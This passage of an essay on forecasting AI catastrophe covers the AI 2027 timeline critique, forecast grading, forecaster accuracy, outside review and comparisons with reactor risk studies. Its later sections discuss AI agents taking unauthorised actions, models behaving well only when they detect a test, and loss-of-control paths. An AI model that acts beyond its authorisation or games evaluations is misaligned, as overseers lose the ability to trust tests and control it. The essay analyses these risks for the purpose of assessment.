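titotal also ran part of the model backwards, much as glaciologists test ice sheet models on past climates. The model includes a term for how much AI speeds up AI research. Run back to 2022, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than it had been then, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was 3 to 30%. And when titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, they matched about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data could not choose between the two structures, just as the sea levels of past warm periods could not show whether ice cliffs collapse.

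The forecasters' preferred version of the model appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but in the code they had entered their own dates instead. titotal first called this a falsehood, then found the dates in a table in the write-up and apologised, but maintained that readers would have been misled.

### What the forecasters accepted

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path, and they withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating progress. They rejected the demand that every part of the model have empirical support, because no data exist for many important factors. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

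The AI 2027 forecasters accepted the critique only in part, repairing their method but keeping their conclusion, unlike the Lewis review of the reactor study, which kept the method and rejected the numbers. Someone in the discussion defended this by saying that the model had only ever been a check that the forecasters' wider view was not absurd. If so, faults in the model should not change that view much, but its graphs should not have persuaded anyone either. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found titotal too strict in places about how closely a model must match past data. A looser standard would not help much here, because curves with opposite implications meet it.

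The criticism did affect the dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, which he attributed partly to corrections to the model. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. By January 2026 Lifland had moved his median to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in the nine months to January 2026. Several newspapers reported a bigger change because they compared the authors' new medians with 2027, the year the authors had once thought most likely. If a forecast allows for AGI arriving very late, its median is later than its most likely year, so the two dates differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

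The dates then began to move earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating that date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. With those values, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

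The wait depends heavily on the uplift. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which shortens the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. At 1.04, the wait is 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs for each method, and all three methods feed into the same larger model. The group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs for the full one.

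### Grading the pace

The group also checks its story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored each measurable prediction 1 if progress was exactly as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it was half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. The group had predicted that the best score on one programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

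The score depends on how the group combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 gives 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. The score also depends on which version of a prediction is used. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. The argument over whether nuclear winter had shrunk also depended on a choice between two versions of the 1983 estimate.

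In the later update, the pace rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. The group had dropped its older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores that progress fell far short of, and this may explain some of the rise. The group also grades its own predictions, although it publishes the spreadsheet.

An older forecast shows the value of checking a model's inputs separately. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI would arrive. According to the retrospective, she predicted spending on AI and the price of computing fairly well, but assumed that better algorithms would make computing 30% more effective each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies effectiveness by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. This one wrong input was enough to spoil the result.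 But checking inputs, like checking the failure rates of reactor pumps and valves, can't reveal a process that the model leaves out.

None of this grading directly tests the risk of catastrophe. If AI arrived exactly on the predicted dates, that would support Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build the relevant systems, but it wouldn't show whether those systems would seek power or whether anyone could stop them. Another reader of the grading post observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

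### Do accurate forecasters agree about the risk?

If people who predict AI well in the short run also agreed about its long-run danger, their agreement would be some evidence about the danger. The scoring of the sea-level experts rested on similar reasoning. The 2022 tournament allows a first attempt at this test for AI, because the answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

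| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts, who were also the more worried group, did better on all four. The four outcomes had a common cause, since language models improved faster than expected at everything. Multiplying the probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', but this treats the outcomes as independent, which repeats the error of multiplying the failure rates of generators that share a fuel tank. If the outcomes amount to a single surprise, the experts' advantage is nearer 2.5 to 1.

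The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts just expect technology to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and a simple extrapolation of past trends did better than individuals in either group.

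The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found practically no correlation. Neither the more worried nor the less worried participants can therefore be dismissed as worse forecasters. But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging the risk, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. The others covered subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture.

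Forecasts for 2025 from one survey were mixed in accuracy, even within AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the outlook behind *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents overestimated the year-end score on the same programming test, predicting 88% when it was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

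More tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute also runs a continuing panel on AI, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its plan to find the panel's most accurate members and see what else they believe. That would be a better test than the first because it would score people on questions about AI.

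### Near misses by AI agents

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had taken unauthorised actions. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they may be precursors, like the equipment failures that American analysts used to estimate how often reactor cores would be damaged.

An AI version of that calculation needs a measure of how much agents are used, a complete record of incidents, and the probability that each incident would have led to a catastrophe. The table shows how two people could apply the calculation to the same 20 disclosed incidents in a year with 100 million agent tasks. Every number in it is invented.

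| Input | Reassuring reading | Alarmed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed | 20 | 20 |
| Share of all incidents disclosed | All | One in ten |
| Chance that developers don't stop the agent in time | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that it then keeps operating outside their control | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody then prevents permanent, worldwide harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

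The readings differ by a factor of 10,000, although no single entry differs by more than a factor of ten. A year without a catastrophe would hardly help to choose between them, since such a year has a 90% chance even under the alarming reading.

Both readings have some support. The developers found these incidents, and each ended well short of disaster. But developers can disclose only the incidents they notice, and an agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be harder to notice. This possibility also undermines multiplying the three barriers' separate chances of failure. If one ability helps an agent past all three, the chance that they all fail is higher than that product.

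The count of tasks matters because incidents can increase even when agents are not becoming less reliable. If incidents rose from 20 among 100 million tasks to 60 among a billion, the number would triple while the rate per task fell by 70%. Both the rate and the total are needed, because the danger to the world depends on the total.

Reactor analysts also agreed on the final accident they were concerned with and had event trees leading to it. Researchers have not agreed on a list of paths to loss of control over AI, and it can also be unclear whether an incident completed a step on any of them. A valve that sticks open loses water whatever the reason, but an agent that exceeds its instructions because it misread them has not necessarily shown the tendency to seek power that worries Carlsmith. Until researchers can specify the paths, the 2026 incidents are better evidence that unauthorised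 action happens than of how often it would end in catastrophe.

### What an outside review would need

Laboratories publish reports on the risks of their own models, and outside evaluators have examined some of these reports. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. AI developers could adopt outside evaluation more easily than the other tests because it needs no past catastrophe.

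The review of *AI 2027* shows that outsiders can find more errors when a forecast's code is public. titotal found the mismatch between the fitted curve and the dates in the code by reading about 300 lines of the forecasters' public program. An outsider with only the published description would probably have missed it. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal also explained an error in how the institute had framed a survey question to its AI panel, and the institute revised its report.

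The evidence behind an AI company's risk report includes unreleased models and internal records, which volunteers cannot download. Embedded evaluators could see this evidence, but the company could end their access, which would give it some influence over what they write. CERN's in-house reviewers also had good access, but they were close to the project.

Reviewers would also need to talk to staff below senior management. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers put the target risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the actual risk was about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers'. Engineers at the company that made the failed seals had warned of the danger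 six months before the explosion, and the day before the launch they argued against it for hours.

A body like the Lewis committee would also need an estimate detailed enough to criticize. Lewis's group could say that the study's error bounds were too narrow because the study had printed them, along with the failure rates and fault trees behind them. If a laboratory reports only that a risk is "low", reviewers can disagree but can't trace the disagreement to a particular input. The committee also reported to a regulator that could act on its findings. Price wrote in 2023 that no institution yet had comparable responsibility for AI. Embedded evaluators will have more influence if their findings go to someone with the power to delay a release.

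### The same question for rival groups

In an AI version of a model intercomparison, rival groups would use the same definition of catastrophe, the same deadline and the same account of how capable AI becomes, and each would estimate the probability of every later step.

In an invented example, one group puts the total risk at 10% and another at 1%. The first might think there is an 80% chance that dangerous systems arrive by the deadline and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if they do, while the second puts these at 20% and 5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4 for arrival and 2.5 for catastrophe after arrival. Asking both groups to assume that the systems arrive in 2035 would take little effort, and it would let them set aside the first disagreement and work on the second.

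Something close to this test already exists for timing. Three sets of forecasters used one of the *AI 2027* models with their own inputs, and their medians were 2027, 2028 and 2032. Since the model was the same, the five-year spread came entirely from the inputs. titotal instead varied the model, drawing six curves of different shapes that each arguably fit METR's data. The resulting dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

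Shared definitions are hard to achieve, even within one group. In 2026 the AI Futures Project discovered that its own authors had been answering different questions. Some were forecasting when AI milestones would arrive, allowing for the possibility that governments would slow development, while others were forecasting when they would arrive if nobody slowed it.

The climate models that Los Alamos and its critics used calculate cooling from laws of physics that scientists have tested elsewhere. A forecaster given agreed inputs about AI has no such laws to apply and relies mostly on judgement. Giving two groups the same inputs could therefore show where they disagree, but if they agreed, it would show only that their judgements match, and those judgements may come from the same few papers.

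### No natural trials to count

Physicists could bound the risk from colliders by counting the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in nature, but advanced AI systems have no natural equivalent to count.

People have run AI systems many times without a catastrophe, but that record gives no useful bound on the risk when future use will be as large or larger, even if the systems stay exactly the same. If AI agents have completed 100 million tasks without a catastrophe, the rate is below 3 in 100 million per task with 95% confidence, by the same rule that applies to reactor-years without an accident. At that upper limit, the next 100 million tasks could still cause three catastrophes. The collider argument worked because vastly more collisions had already occurred in nature than the experiment would add.

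AI systems will change, and the worry is about systems more capable than any in the record. The survivorship problem also applies here, and observations of other planets or old stars can't correct for it, because no one has observed another civilisation that built advanced AI.

### Three differences from physics

AI systems change between studies, which makes it harder to use later studies to correct earlier estimates. Antarctic ice was as strong in 2026 as in 2016, so studies across that decade could correct one another's estimates of the same material. In Anthropic's surveys, staff's reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the first survey covered only heavy users and the second figure may be too high. A careful review that took seven months would have described a tool its users had already replaced. Reactors also changed after accidents and risk studies, but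 owners modified them over years and kept the basic design.

An AI system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Soot absorbs as much light in a laboratory as it does over a city, provided the particles are the same. But an AI system's behaviour comes from training, which rewards what the trainers can check. *AI 2027* raised the possibility that a model would learn to be honest only about things the evaluation process can verify.

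A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter whether a dangerous system can detect a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, that a safe system passes the test 99% of the time, and that a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 2%. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it detects a test, and so passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. How much a pass should lower the estimate therefore depends on the pass rate for dangerous systems, which nobody can measure without having some to test.

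The third difference is that a forecast about AI can change the risk it estimates. A warning about a glacier may change what coastal cities build, but it won't change how the ice breaks. A warning about AI can lead governments to restrict it or companies to add safeguards, and it might also prompt a rival to hurry. If a group forecasts a 20% risk, governments act on it and no catastrophe follows, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been correct and the catastrophe was avoided through government action or by chance.

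The AI Futures Project dealt with this by making its forecasts conditional. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasters do not have to guess what governments will do. This also makes the forecasts harder to test. If governments or companies slow AI down, the condition fails, and a late arrival no longer counts against the forecast. Critics and forecasters would then have to argue about how fast AI would have developed without the slowdown.

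### If the argument is wrong

Estimates of AI catastrophe are high enough that accounting for a possible flaw in the argument can raise or lower them. The table applies Ord and colleagues' formula to an argument with a 30% chance of being unsound.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 14.6% |
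| 20% | 40% | 26% |

A reader who thinks power-seeking AI is the only serious danger will choose a low value for the second column, because they think little danger remains if the argument about power-seeking is wrong. A reader who thinks the argument overlooks other routes to disaster, such as misuse or a war over the technology, may choose a high value. Neither can support their choice just by pointing out that the argument might be wrong.

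Forecasters already make this correction informally. In 2025 Lifland's preferred model put the median arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He wrote in 2026 that the later date looked more accurate. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the newest model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. The formula also gives 60% if there is a one in five chance that the model is unsound and, in that case, a 20% chance of an automated coder by that date.

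Price argues that wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for one, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to set the concern aside. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. To bring a 5% estimate below that limit just by doubting the argument for it, a reader would have to give the argument less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being sound and believe that AI poses no other danger.

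One objection is that such a low limit would forbid almost any new technology that someone could connect with human extinction. Price answers that this objection concerns tiny probabilities, and that the ones claimed for AI are far from tiny. He is right about the published figures, though Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people still have to settle whether to believe those figures. His principle is also easier to use in deciding whether to take the risk seriously than in deciding what to do about it. A precaution can fail or have dangers of its own, so a government that accepts his burden of proof still has to compare the risks with and without the precaution.
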